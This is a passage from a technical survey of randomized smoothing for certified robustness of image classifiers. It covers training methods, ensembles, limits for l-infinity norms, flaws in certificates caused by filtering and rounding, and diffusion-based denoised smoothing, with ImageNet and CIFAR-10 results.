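A still simpler idea is to reward f for giving the same output on every noisy copy of an image. If the output never changes, p_A is 1. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a penalty for disagreement to the usual loss on noisy images. For one noisy copy x + z, the total is

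−log s_c(x + z) − λ · Σ_k ŝ_k · log s_k(x + z),

where the sum runs over all classes k, and ŝ_k is the average score of class k over the noisy copies. The second term is the cross-entropy between the average output and the output on this copy. It equals a measure of how far the two differ plus the entropy of the average. Both parts matter. When Jeong and Shin penalized only the difference, a large λ often pushed the outputs toward equal scores for all classes, which is a consistent but useless answer.

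Two noisy copies per image are enough, and λ is the only important new setting. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, training took 8.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 hours for plain noise training, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv.

This small change raised certified accuracy by a surprisingly large amount. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 42.2% to 57.6%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 75.9%. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 20, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 8.3% to 27.0%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 65.7% to 59.0%.

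The penalty does not involve the correct label, so it also rewards f for being consistently wrong. In an MNIST experiment with λ = 40, networks often gave every image the largest possible radius even when their accuracy was no better than guessing.

### Averaging several networks

Using an ensemble as the base classifier can also raise p_A without a new loss. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) train k networks that differ only in their random seeds, average the networks' raw class scores on each noisy copy, and count a vote for the class with the highest average.

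To see why this helps, consider the margin, the top class's raw score minus the runner-up's. It varies with the noise, and the top class gets the vote whenever the margin is positive. If the margin is roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation v, and there is only one serious rival, then p_A = Φ(μ/v). The certified radius is therefore σμ/v, and anything that shrinks v enlarges it in proportion. Averaging k similar networks leaves the mean about the same and multiplies the variance by

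(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between two networks' responses to the same noise. If ζ were 0.5, three networks would increase the radius by 22%, ten by 35%, and no number of networks by more than 41%. Horváth and colleagues likewise found that three to five networks gave most of the improvement.

Running one network on more noisy copies is no substitute for adding networks, because it only estimates the same p_A more precisely. In one example with 1,000 draws, using 50 networks instead of one raised the expected radius by 191%, whereas giving the single network 50 times as many draws raised it by 28%. More draws can substitute for more networks only when the image is already near CERTIFY's ceiling.

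An ensemble can improve both clean and certified accuracy, unlike a stronger penalty. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten networks trained with plain noise at σ = 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 69.0%, up from 65.8% for one network, and a certified accuracy at radius 0.5 of 49.8%, up from 42.2%. An ensemble of k networks requires k times the training and up to k times the computation per vote. Stopping as soon as the first two networks agree avoids much of the extra computation per vote. In another ensemble of ten, this made certification about three times faster and kept 81% of the gain in average radius.

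### ImageNet results

Carlini and colleagues collected the best ImageNet results from each paper. The table shows certified accuracy at three radii, with the clean accuracy of the same classifier in brackets. The SmoothAdv entry at radius 1.0 comes from Salman and colleagues.

| Training method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain noise (Cohen et al.) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
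| SmoothAdv | 56% (65%) | 43% (54%) | 27% (40%) |
| MACER | 57% (68%) | 43% (64%) | 25% (48%) |
| Consistency | 50% (55%) | 44% (55%) | 24% (41%) |
| Ensembles | 57% (66%) | 45% (57%) | 29% (45%) |

Most entries are 5 to 10 points above Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same radius. Consistency regularization at radius 0.5 is the exception, with a gain of one point. Jeong and Shin trained ImageNet networks only at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, so their entry comes from a network trained with more noise than the others in that column, which also explains its low clean accuracy.

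The gains from SmoothAdv and consistency regularization came with a loss of 2 to 4 points of clean accuracy at comparable noise levels. The ensembles kept clean accuracy roughly the same, and MACER raised it. MACER's advantage is less certain on CIFAR-10. Jeong and Shin tested the released networks on all 10,000 test images, instead of the 500 consecutive ones that Zhai and colleagues had used, and got somewhat lower figures. In their tests, MACER's clean accuracy was higher than plain training's at σ = 0.25 (79.5% against 76.6%) but lower at σ = 0.5 and 1.0.

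At radius 0.5, certified accuracy stalled near 57%. The differences between SmoothAdv, MACER and the ensembles are smaller than the sampling error with 500 test images, and none of the other specially trained networks that Carlini and colleagues list did better. One reason is that certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, which was 65% to 68% for these networks. Cohen and colleagues' network already certified this radius for about 73% of the images it classified correctly, and MACER's did so for 84%. Better training could at most close the gap between certified and clean accuracy. Going much higher required an f that classifies more noisy images correctly. Pretrained denoisers provided one in 2022, raising certified accuracy to 71%.

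### Easy images gained and hard images lost

Many of these papers summarize a classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that relying on this number has misled the field. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with their own networks, seven based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

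The trouble is that Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.27σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.03σ. If p_A starts below 0.5, raising it adds nothing unless it ends up above 0.5. On a test set split evenly between two classes, with 100,000 draws per image, a classifier that always predicts the first class has an average radius of 1.9σ. A classifier that gets 90% of the votes right on every image averages only 1.26σ.

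Sun and colleagues then found that the newer methods they tested, including SmoothAdv and consistency regularization, raised p_A on easy images and lowered it on hard ones compared with plain noise training. Plain training kept the highest clean accuracy. They also showed that one can deliberately reproduce the gains in average radius by modifying plain training to discard images with a low p_A, repeat the easy ones more often and choose difficult noise for them. This gave the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10.

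The certified accuracies in the table avoid this flaw because each image counts equally once it reaches the given radius. But they also favor images that the network classifies reliably under noise. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires a p_A of at least 97.7%, so raising an image's p_A from 30% to 60% leaves the certified accuracy at that radius unchanged. Sun and colleagues point out that when a face recognition system must work for everyone, a large average radius does little good if the network fails on some faces.

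### Use in 2025 and 2026

MACER's loss is still used outside image classification. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) adds it to reinforcement learning for agents that plan routes in a shared space while an attacker alters what they observe. The paper uses MACER rather than SmoothAdv because MACER needs only one extra forward pass per batch, while SmoothAdv would roughly double the computation needed for training. Adding the MACER loss to the reinforcement learning loss made training unstable, so the method takes a separate small step on the MACER loss after each ordinary training step. This gave the largest average certified radius in the experiments, 0.207.

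Recent work on image classifiers mostly treats these objectives as background. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still presents plain noise, SmoothAdv and MACER as the standard ways to train a base classifier, though its subject is denoising. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, cite SmoothAdv and consistency regularization as earlier work but train their own architecture with an ordinary loss on noisy images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe special training as one of the field's two main directions but build their classifiers from pretrained denoisers, the other direction.

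## 2020 to 2026: what the exact radius leaves out

Better training raises p_A, but some weaknesses of the certificate remain at any p_A. The guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm and implies only a weak guarantee for ℓ∞. It uses no information about f except the vote shares. Adding noise can also eliminate small classes from the predictions, and the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, while computers round.

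### Converting to the ℓ∞ norm

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d converts it to an ℓ∞ radius. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers every perturbation of up to 2.3 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, but only a third of a grey level on ImageNet, where d = 150,528.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) note in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that computer vision researchers usually study ℓ∞ attacks of 8 or 16 grey levels. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 12.2 to contain every 8-level attack. Since CERTIFY can't return a radius above 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white pixel values.

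The conversion works well enough for small images and small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to two grey levels per pixel, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of test images with a smoothed classifier, while the best deterministic method in their comparison certified 54.0%.

### Can other noise do better?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms, and later work confirmed this for ℓ1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) works out which shape of noise is best for a given norm, and for ℓ1 it is a cube. On ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, uniform noise in a cube gave 42% certified accuracy, compared with 26% for Laplace noise.

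For ℓ∞, three groups proved in early 2020 that no such improvement is available. Their results differ in what they assume about the noise.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that every coordinate gets an independent draw from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. They also assume that the certificate uses only p_A and p_B. Their proof considers a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, whatever the distribution. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε moves the sum by εd. To move it by a few multiples of σ√d, the attacker needs an ε of only a few multiples of σ/√d. For p_A ≥ 1/2, this gives

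R∞ ≤ σ/(2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

Gaussian noise with the conversion above already achieves

R∞ = σ/(2√d) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which shrinks with d at the same rate. With two classes and a 90–10 vote, no noise of this type can certify more than 1.75 times the Gaussian radius. At 99.9% the formula allows a factor of 7, but a sharper version for a family that includes Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise brings it down to 3.4.

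Uniform noise in a cube, which works best for ℓ1, is far worse for ℓ∞. Two cubes offset slightly in every coordinate hardly overlap in high dimensions, so the ℓ∞ radius is always below 2√3σ/d. For σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, this limit is 0.0015 grey levels, while Gaussian noise can certify up to 0.6.

These bounds don't show whether a network can classify inputs more reliably under some noise shapes, which would raise p_A. Kumar and colleagues tested this by retraining CIFAR-10 networks on noise of different shapes, and found that the typical p_A depended on σ and hardly at all on the shape.

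Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independent coordinates. They require that, for every base classifier, g's answer is safe against all ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε whenever the top class leads by more than a set margin. The noise distribution must therefore stay almost the same after any allowed shift, since otherwise the shift could change some classifier's output too often. A perturbation whose entries are all +ε or −ε has ℓ2 length ε√d, and the number of such perturbations that can be mutually perpendicular grows in proportion to d. The noise must be widely spread along all of these directions, so for 99% of the coordinates the variance must grow at least in proportion to ε²d. The standard deviation therefore grows at least like √d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise.

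The theorem is much more informative about how fast the required noise grows than about how much is needed. For 8 grey levels on ImageNet and a lead of 50 percentage points, its constants require an average noise level of only about 0.6, while Gaussian noise would need a level of 18. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants.

A requirement for heavy noise also doesn't prove that classification under heavy noise is impossible, as Yang and colleagues point out. They prove a more direct limit, which says that for large d, a method whose certificate uses only class probabilities can't have nontrivial certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d. This holds for any noise distribution, even one that changes from input to input.

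### Larger images tolerate more noise

At a fixed vote, the bounds of Kumar and colleagues shrink as d grows only if σ stays the same. Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can grow with resolution, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. They show that a hummingbird in an image with noise of σ = 0.5 is easy to recognize at 224 × 224 pixels but hard at 56 × 56.

Their averaging construction doubles σ and the ℓ2 radius each time the image's width and height double. Converting the ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing by √d, which also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same at every resolution. If a thumbnail contains enough information for the task, a larger image therefore neither weakens nor improves the ℓ∞ guarantee, because the classifier still works from the thumbnail.

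Experiments on resized images are consistent with this argument. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels, raised σ in proportion to the width, and got similar ℓ∞ accuracy curves at all three sizes. Kumar and colleagues shrank the images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. At a fixed σ of 0.12, p_A rose enough with resolution to offset the 1/√d factor.

The resolution argument is correct for two copies of the same picture, but people mostly use large images for tasks that small ones can't support. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values, so the ℓ∞ radius is nearly seven times smaller.

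Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before smoothing, and later papers do so. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that excludes directions in which the data hardly vary but an attacker could still perturb the input. Perturbations along the excluded directions then have no effect, so the certified region has a much larger volume. The usual radius applies along the remaining directions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each. Sun, Mao and Vechev later used the name "dual randomized smoothing" for an unrelated method.

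### Different classifiers, same votes

Cohen et al.'s radius is the largest that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, but a particular network's true radius may be far larger. In their 2019 example, the base classifier returns class B on an interval around x and class A elsewhere. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.668 to 0.668, A wins at x = 0 with 50.4% of the votes. The certified radius is 0.01, but g returns A everywhere, so the true radius is infinite. Cohen et al. prove that an interval with half-width −Φ⁻¹(Φ(τ)/2) makes the certified radius τ, which can be arbitrarily small, while the true radius remains infinite.

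This classifier differs from a linear one with the same vote in the slope of A's vote share. At x, the share falls at a rate of 0.4 per unit of distance for the linear classifier and at a rate of zero for the interval. The slope can be estimated from the noisy copies that CERTIFY already draws, by summing the noise vectors of the copies that f assigned to A and dividing by nσ².

Two groups built certificates from this in 2020 by finding the worst base classifier that matches both the vote and the slope. If the slope is zero and there are two classes, this classifier returns A only between two parallel planes equidistant from x. The table gives the radius for this case, where knowing the slope adds the most.

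| p_A | Radius from the vote alone | Radius if the slope is known to be zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.504 | 0.01σ | 0.14σ |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |

The gain in radius is large when the vote is close, but only 6% when the top class gets 99.9% of the vote. Even in the interval example, the new radius is 0.14, while the true radius is infinite.

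*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports gains of this kind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gains were significant for ℓ1 attacks and attacks on a single colour channel, and smaller for general ℓ2 attacks. This makes sense, since an ℓ2 attacker can follow the steepest slope and the other attackers often can't.

The four researchers who had proved the ℓ∞ limit for independent noise were more negative in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They proved that their certificate is the best possible given the vote and the slope, but that its advantage is still fairly small. Estimating the slope reduces that advantage further, because the slope has a component for every pixel value, while a vote share is a single number. With 100,000 draws on ImageNet, a direct estimate would have an error of length about 1.2/σ,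 three times the steepest slope that any vote share can have. Both groups developed better estimators, but the second group still describes its improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as marginal.

Varying the noise is another option. In the interval example, raising σ from 1 to 2 lifts A's share at x from 50% to 74%, while A's share under the linear classifier stays at 50%. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues that votes under several noise distributions could in theory bring the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one.

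### Adding a Lipschitz constant

The worst-case classifier in Cohen et al.'s proof jumps from A to B at a flat boundary. Networks trained on noisy images tend to change more gradually, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses this to derive a larger radius, assuming a Lipschitz constant L for f's class scores.

The effect is easiest to see with two classes and a smoothed classifier that averages scores. If a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most L per unit of distance, the worst case is a ramp of width 1/L instead of a jump. If σ = 0.5 and class A has an average score of 0.9, the smoothing formula alone gives a radius of 0.64. With L = 1, the Lipschitz constant alone gives 0.40, and combining the two gives 0.74, 16% more than smoothing alone. With L = 4, the gain is only 1% because the ramp is so steep.

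The method needs a small Lipschitz constant L, which is rarely proven for large networks. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound that is far too large, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Measuring how steep a network is near particular images may help explain why attacks fail well beyond the certified radius, but a certificate requires an upper bound that holds everywhere the proof uses it.

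The same paper also recovers some of the radius that CERTIFY loses by setting p_B to 1 − p_A. It uses a first batch of draws to put the classes into groups. The leader and the runner-up get a group each, and the rest share one. If the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, the procedure takes classes out of it until it no longer does. A fresh batch then provides a bound for each group. The failure probability α is divided among only these few groups, whereas bounding every class separately would divide it among all the classes, 1,000 of them on ImageNet. This method can certify an image whose top class has less than half the votes, on which CERTIFY would abstain.

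### Discarding unclear copies

Some systems discard noisy copies of an input on which the network is unsure and compute vote shares from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting these shares into Cohen et al.'s formula can produce false certificates.

Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten and class A gets 90% of those that remain. The proof uses the probability of a fixed region of the input space, which here is the set of copies that the filter keeps and f assigns to A. That probability is only 9%. The 90% is this probability divided by the 10% probability that the filter keeps a copy, and moving the image changes both.

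Their smallest counterexample has σ = 1 and a filter that discards noisy copies between −1 and 1. Copies below −1 are labelled 0, and copies above 1 are labelled 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the kept copies, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the predicted label changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the error. Label 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and label 1 has 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. This correction is valid for any fixed filter and requires no extra runs of the network.

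Sometimes the shares of the kept copies are still usable. If the filter keeps a convex region, the ordinary formula remains valid. If the spread of the kept noise has a provable limit wherever the image moves, a version of Li et al.'s Rényi bound applies. Khilji and colleagues tested this with a filter that keeps two narrow bands of the input space, using σ = 0.25 and 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. The table shows how many images each method classified correctly and certified.

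| Method | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter, Rényi bound on kept copies | 892 | 381 |
| Filter, shares of all copies | 725 | 0 |
| No filter, ordinary smoothing | 948 | 529 |

The Rényi bound rescues much of what the simple correction loses, but smoothing without a filter is still ahead.

They also examined AuditVotes, a published smoothing method whose code discards copies with a confidence of 0.9 or less. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this removed about half the copies. The method's formula gives 60.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but the corrected formula gives only 32.0%, less than the 39.2% reached by smoothing without a filter. In a set of 128 images chosen without looking at the network's output, they confirmed 12 cases in which the answer changed inside the reported radius. When they compared nine thresholds for the filter, not filtering worked best.

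### Classes that shrink or vanish

The interval example has an infinite radius only because smoothing has removed class B, so g never returns it. An interval remains after smoothing only if its half-width is more than 0.674σ. A narrower interval contains less than half the noise, even when the noise is centred on it.

In high dimensions, smoothing can eliminate a class even if its region is large. If a class occupies a ball with a radius smaller than the typical noise length, σ√d, the smoothed classifier g never predicts that class, even at the centre. For σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, this happens to balls with a radius below about 97, a quarter of the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Smoothing can also shrink regions that extend to infinity. If class B occupies one quadrant of a plane, g moves the boundary inward near the corner, and a point on the diagonal must be at least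 0.54σ from each edge to keep its label.

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove that smoothing shrinks decision regions and that this lowers accuracy for some classes more than for others. Overall accuracy can therefore understate the loss for the most affected classes.

They prove that training with noise does not necessarily fix this, although f could learn a larger region for B to make up for the shrinkage. Training optimizes f to label individual noisy copies correctly, while g is correct on an original image as long as f labels a majority of its noisy copies correctly, and these goals can conflict.

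In a one-dimensional example, half the data are class B, all at 0, and the other half are class A, split equally between −1 and 1. Noise training aims for the base classifier f that labels the most noisy copies correctly. With σ = 1, that classifier returns B between −1.085 and 1.085. At both −1 and 1, 51.5% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so the smoothed classifier g returns B and gets every example of class A wrong. If f instead returned B only between −0.9 and 0.9, it would label slightly fewer noisy copies correctly, but g would be right on all the data.

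Noise hides detail in the input, and smoothing also distorts the decision regions. We can't tell from the drop in clean accuracy at higher noise levels how much each effect contributes.

### Rounding errors

The proof of the exact radius treats the noisy image x + z as a list of real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2023) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this rounding can produce false certificates, including on CIFAR-10.

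The computer rounds the noise z before adding it to the image x. The possible values of the sum then depend on x, and their last digits can reveal which image the noise was added to. A base classifier that reacts to those digits can give very different votes for two almost identical images. The proof rules this out for exact Gaussian noise, where the two sets of noisy copies overlap heavily. Rounding the exact sum x + z would do no harm, because the theorem holds for any f and the rounding can be treated as part of f.

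Voráček and Hein's solution is to put the image and the noise on the same grid. For an ordinary image file, the grid can be the whole grey levels. In outline:

1. Represent each pixel value as a whole number.
2. For each value, draw a whole number k of grey levels as noise. Its probability is the probability that Gaussian noise falls between k − ½ and k + ½ levels. A program can make this draw from random bits, using comparisons between integers.
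3. Add the noise to the pixel value, which is exact for whole numbers, and run f on the result.

Because x is already on the grid, adding rounded noise to x gives the same result as rounding x + z. The procedure is therefore equivalent to adding unrounded Gaussian noise to the image, rounding, and then applying f. Cohen et al.'s theorem applies to the last two steps treated as a single classifier. The network's internal rounding doesn't invalidate the certificate because it is part of f. The certificate covers every altered image within the certified radius that also lies on the grid.

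With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, so rounding it to the nearest level hardly changes the network's input. For the standard classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, the sound procedure gave matching certificates at essentially the same speed. Their false certificates came from constructed examples and are not evidence that the published accuracy figures are far off. But a certificate is supposed to hold for any f, and the usual code does not guarantee that. Khilji and colleagues list the same gap among the limitations of their 2026 experiments, which used rigorous interval arithmetic to compute radii from vote counts but not to generate the noise or run the network.

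## 2020 to 2025: pretrained denoisers bring the method to large models

The training methods of 2019 to 2022 all produce networks specialized for noisy images, usually one for each noise level. These methods don't cover most of the best image classifiers, which their developers trained on clean images at great expense. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues got much better results by using an image generator as the denoiser.

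### Noise, denoise, classify

Denoised smoothing adds Gaussian noise z to the image x, runs a denoiser D on the result, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier h. The smoothed classifier g returns the class k with the highest probability

P(h(D(x + z)) = k).

This requires no new proof, because Cohen et al.'s theorem holds for any f, including the combination of D and h. CERTIFY runs as before. A poor denoiser shrinks the radius but cannot make the certificate false. The guarantee covers only the smoothed combination, so h on its own is no more robust than before.

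Several earlier defences also denoised images before classifying them, but stronger attacks broke those defences. Their denoisers had to remove the attacker's perturbation, which can take almost any form. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, and the theorem guarantees that no perturbation within the certified radius changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. Unlike PixelDP's autoencoder, the denoiser also works without further training the classifier.

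Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Denoisers are usually trained to minimize the squared difference between the denoised image and the original, which rewards accurate pixels whether or not they help the classifier. They therefore added a second objective, that the classifier should give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. Training for this objective requires gradients through the classifier, which the user of a commercial service cannot compute. For such services, they trained the denoiser with public classifiers instead and found that it also worked with classifiers it had not been trained with. They applied it to the image recognition services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai.

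Without a denoiser, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% with only black-box access to the classifier. In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images reached 52%. The gap was wider at radius 1.0, where the ordinary classifier with a denoiser reached 14% and the one trained on noisy images reached 39%. Denoised smoothing avoided retraining the classifier, but the denoisers of 2020 were not good enough to match the accuracy of training on noisy images.

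### Matching a diffusion model to the noise level

Diffusion models are image generators that learn by removing Gaussian noise. In training, the model receives a noisy image

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where z is noise with standard deviation 1. The factor α_t falls from 1, a clean image, to almost 0, pure noise, as the timestep t increases. Given x_t and t, the model predicts the noise, and subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of x.

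Randomized smoothing produces x + σz, which has a different form because the diffusion process shrinks the image as it adds noise. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α_t gives

√α_t · x + √α_t · σ · z.

This matches the training images if √α_t · σ = √(1 − α_t). Squaring both sides and dividing by α_t gives

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

This formula requires the noise level on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which usually runs from −1 to 1, so every distance is twice as large as on the scale from 0 to 1. A noise level of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and α_t = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The program multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and gives the model the timestep where α_t is 0.8. In a common schedule, this timestep is about 30% of the way from the clean image to pure noise. For σ = 1.0, α_t is 0.2, and the timestep is about 70% of the way. A certified radius computed on the model's scale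 must be halved to compare it with other results.

Timesteps are whole numbers, so the match is only approximate. This can make the denoising slightly worse but does not affect the certificate, because the rescaling and the choice of timestep are part of f. A single diffusion model also works for every noise level.

### One denoising step or many

A diffusion model generates a picture in hundreds or thousands of steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, blends that estimate with the current noisy image, adds a little fresh noise, and passes the result to the next step. Carlini and colleagues use only the first estimate of the clean image.

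Carlini et al. argue that the first noisy copy contains all the available information about the original image, and that the fresh noise added during multi-step denoising can only destroy some of it. Using many steps gives sharp, realistic pictures, but many of the details are invented and the picture sometimes shows a different object. Pictures denoised in a single step are blurry but mostly faithful, and classifiers recognized more of them. A single step is also hundreds of times faster, which matters because each certificate requires thousands of noisy copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* also describes errors that accumulate over many steps.

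The fresh noise seems to be a bigger problem than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried an 18-step sampler that adds no noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, a network trained only on that dataset classified 53.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 35.8% after a single step. A larger pretrained classifier improved from 50.8% to 54.0%. The sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, so certification would take far longer.

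A diffusion model used for one step does the same job as Salman et al.'s denoisers, so the job itself can't explain its advantage. To find the cause, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise and tested how well a fixed classifier recognized the denoised CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Training on other noise levels evidently improves denoising at each level.

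### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a classifier with 305 million parameters that correctly classifies 88.6% of clean validation images. They used both publicly available models without further training. They ran the certification on 1,000 random images, with 10,000 noise draws per image.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
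| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 14 points above that of any specially trained network. The lead shrinks to about 10 points at radius 1.0 and is gone by radius 1.5. The best specially trained ensemble in the comparison had 39.8% at radius 1.5, 30.4% at 2.0 and 23.4% at 3.0.

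Carlini and colleagues suspect the denoiser is responsible. At σ = 1.0, so little of the original remains visible that the diffusion model fills in content from another class, which researchers call hallucination, and the classifier then confidently votes for the wrong class. A large radius can be certified only if such votes are very rare. For a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0, at most three of 10,000 noisy copies may get a different label.

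The smaller number of draws explains only a little of the shortfall. The specially trained networks had 100,000 draws per image, so an image could be certified with a slightly higher share of stray votes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, retested Cohen et al.'s networks with 10,000 draws and got 10.4% at radius 3.0, compared with the original 12%.

### How much the classifier contributes

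The comparison with specially trained networks is uneven because BEiT had learned from a much larger image collection than the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Carlini and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to examine the effect of extra data. At radius 0.5, a pretrained classifier behind the diffusion model had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 had 55.7%, less than several specially trained networks. The second classifier reached 63.8% after some further training on denoised CIFAR-10 images, without any outside data, so much of its disadvantage had come from never having trained on denoised images.

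On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues put an ordinary ResNet-50 behind the same diffusion model and got 49.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Cohen et al.'s ResNet-50, trained on noisy images and used without a denoiser, got 48.6%. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned BEiT on noisy images and used it without a denoiser, and got 70.2%, almost the same as Carlini et al.'s 71.1%.

So most of the improvement at this radius came from the better classifier. The denoiser let that classifier be used without retraining, which helps when retraining is expensive or impossible. But for someone who can fine-tune a large classifier on noisy images, using a diffusion model this way adds little accuracy and a great deal of computation.

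### Voting on several reconstructions

Later methods try to get more out of the denoised images. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, return to the full random process but run it many times. They show that an ideal diffusion model, started from a noisy copy v, produces a clean image y with a probability density proportional to

p(y) · exp(−‖y − v‖₂²/2σ²),

where p(y) is the density of y among natural images. This is Bayes' rule. The process favours images that are both typical of the data and close to the noisy copy. Any one reconstruction can show the wrong class, but the correct class often has most of the probability.

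DensePure therefore makes 40 reconstructions of each noisy copy, classifies them all and uses the majority label as that copy's vote. If each reconstruction has a 70% chance of showing the right class, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. The votes of different noisy copies then agree more often, which raises p_A. Cohen et al.'s theorem still applies because it allows f to be random.

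Their experiments also help explain why one denoising step had seemed better than many. Taking more steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote among reconstructions but raised it with the vote, because the reconstructions were sharper and the vote averaged out their randomness.

DensePure makes 40 reconstructions of each noisy copy, and each reconstruction takes 10 steps. That is 400 runs of the diffusion model per copy, or four million for a certificate from 10,000 copies. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds for the 10,000 runs that one-step denoising needs. At that speed, DensePure would take about 61 hours per image. Xiao and colleagues report that 10 reconstructions with two steps each still give useful certificates.

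Zhang and colleagues designed DiffSmooth to get a similar benefit with less computation. It denoises each copy once, makes 21 versions of the result, each with a different draw of milder noise, and averages the classifier's scores across them. Because classifying is much faster than denoising, the extra classifications add about 40% to the total time. A ResNet-50 took 11 seconds to classify 10,000 images.

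DiffSmooth fine-tunes its classifier on noisy images, so the classifier does badly on denoised images unless they get a second round of noise. BEiT's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% with denoising alone and 77.2% with the second round of noise. This fine-tuning removes part of the original appeal of denoised smoothing, which worked with an unmodified classifier.

### Fine-tuning on the faithful reconstructions

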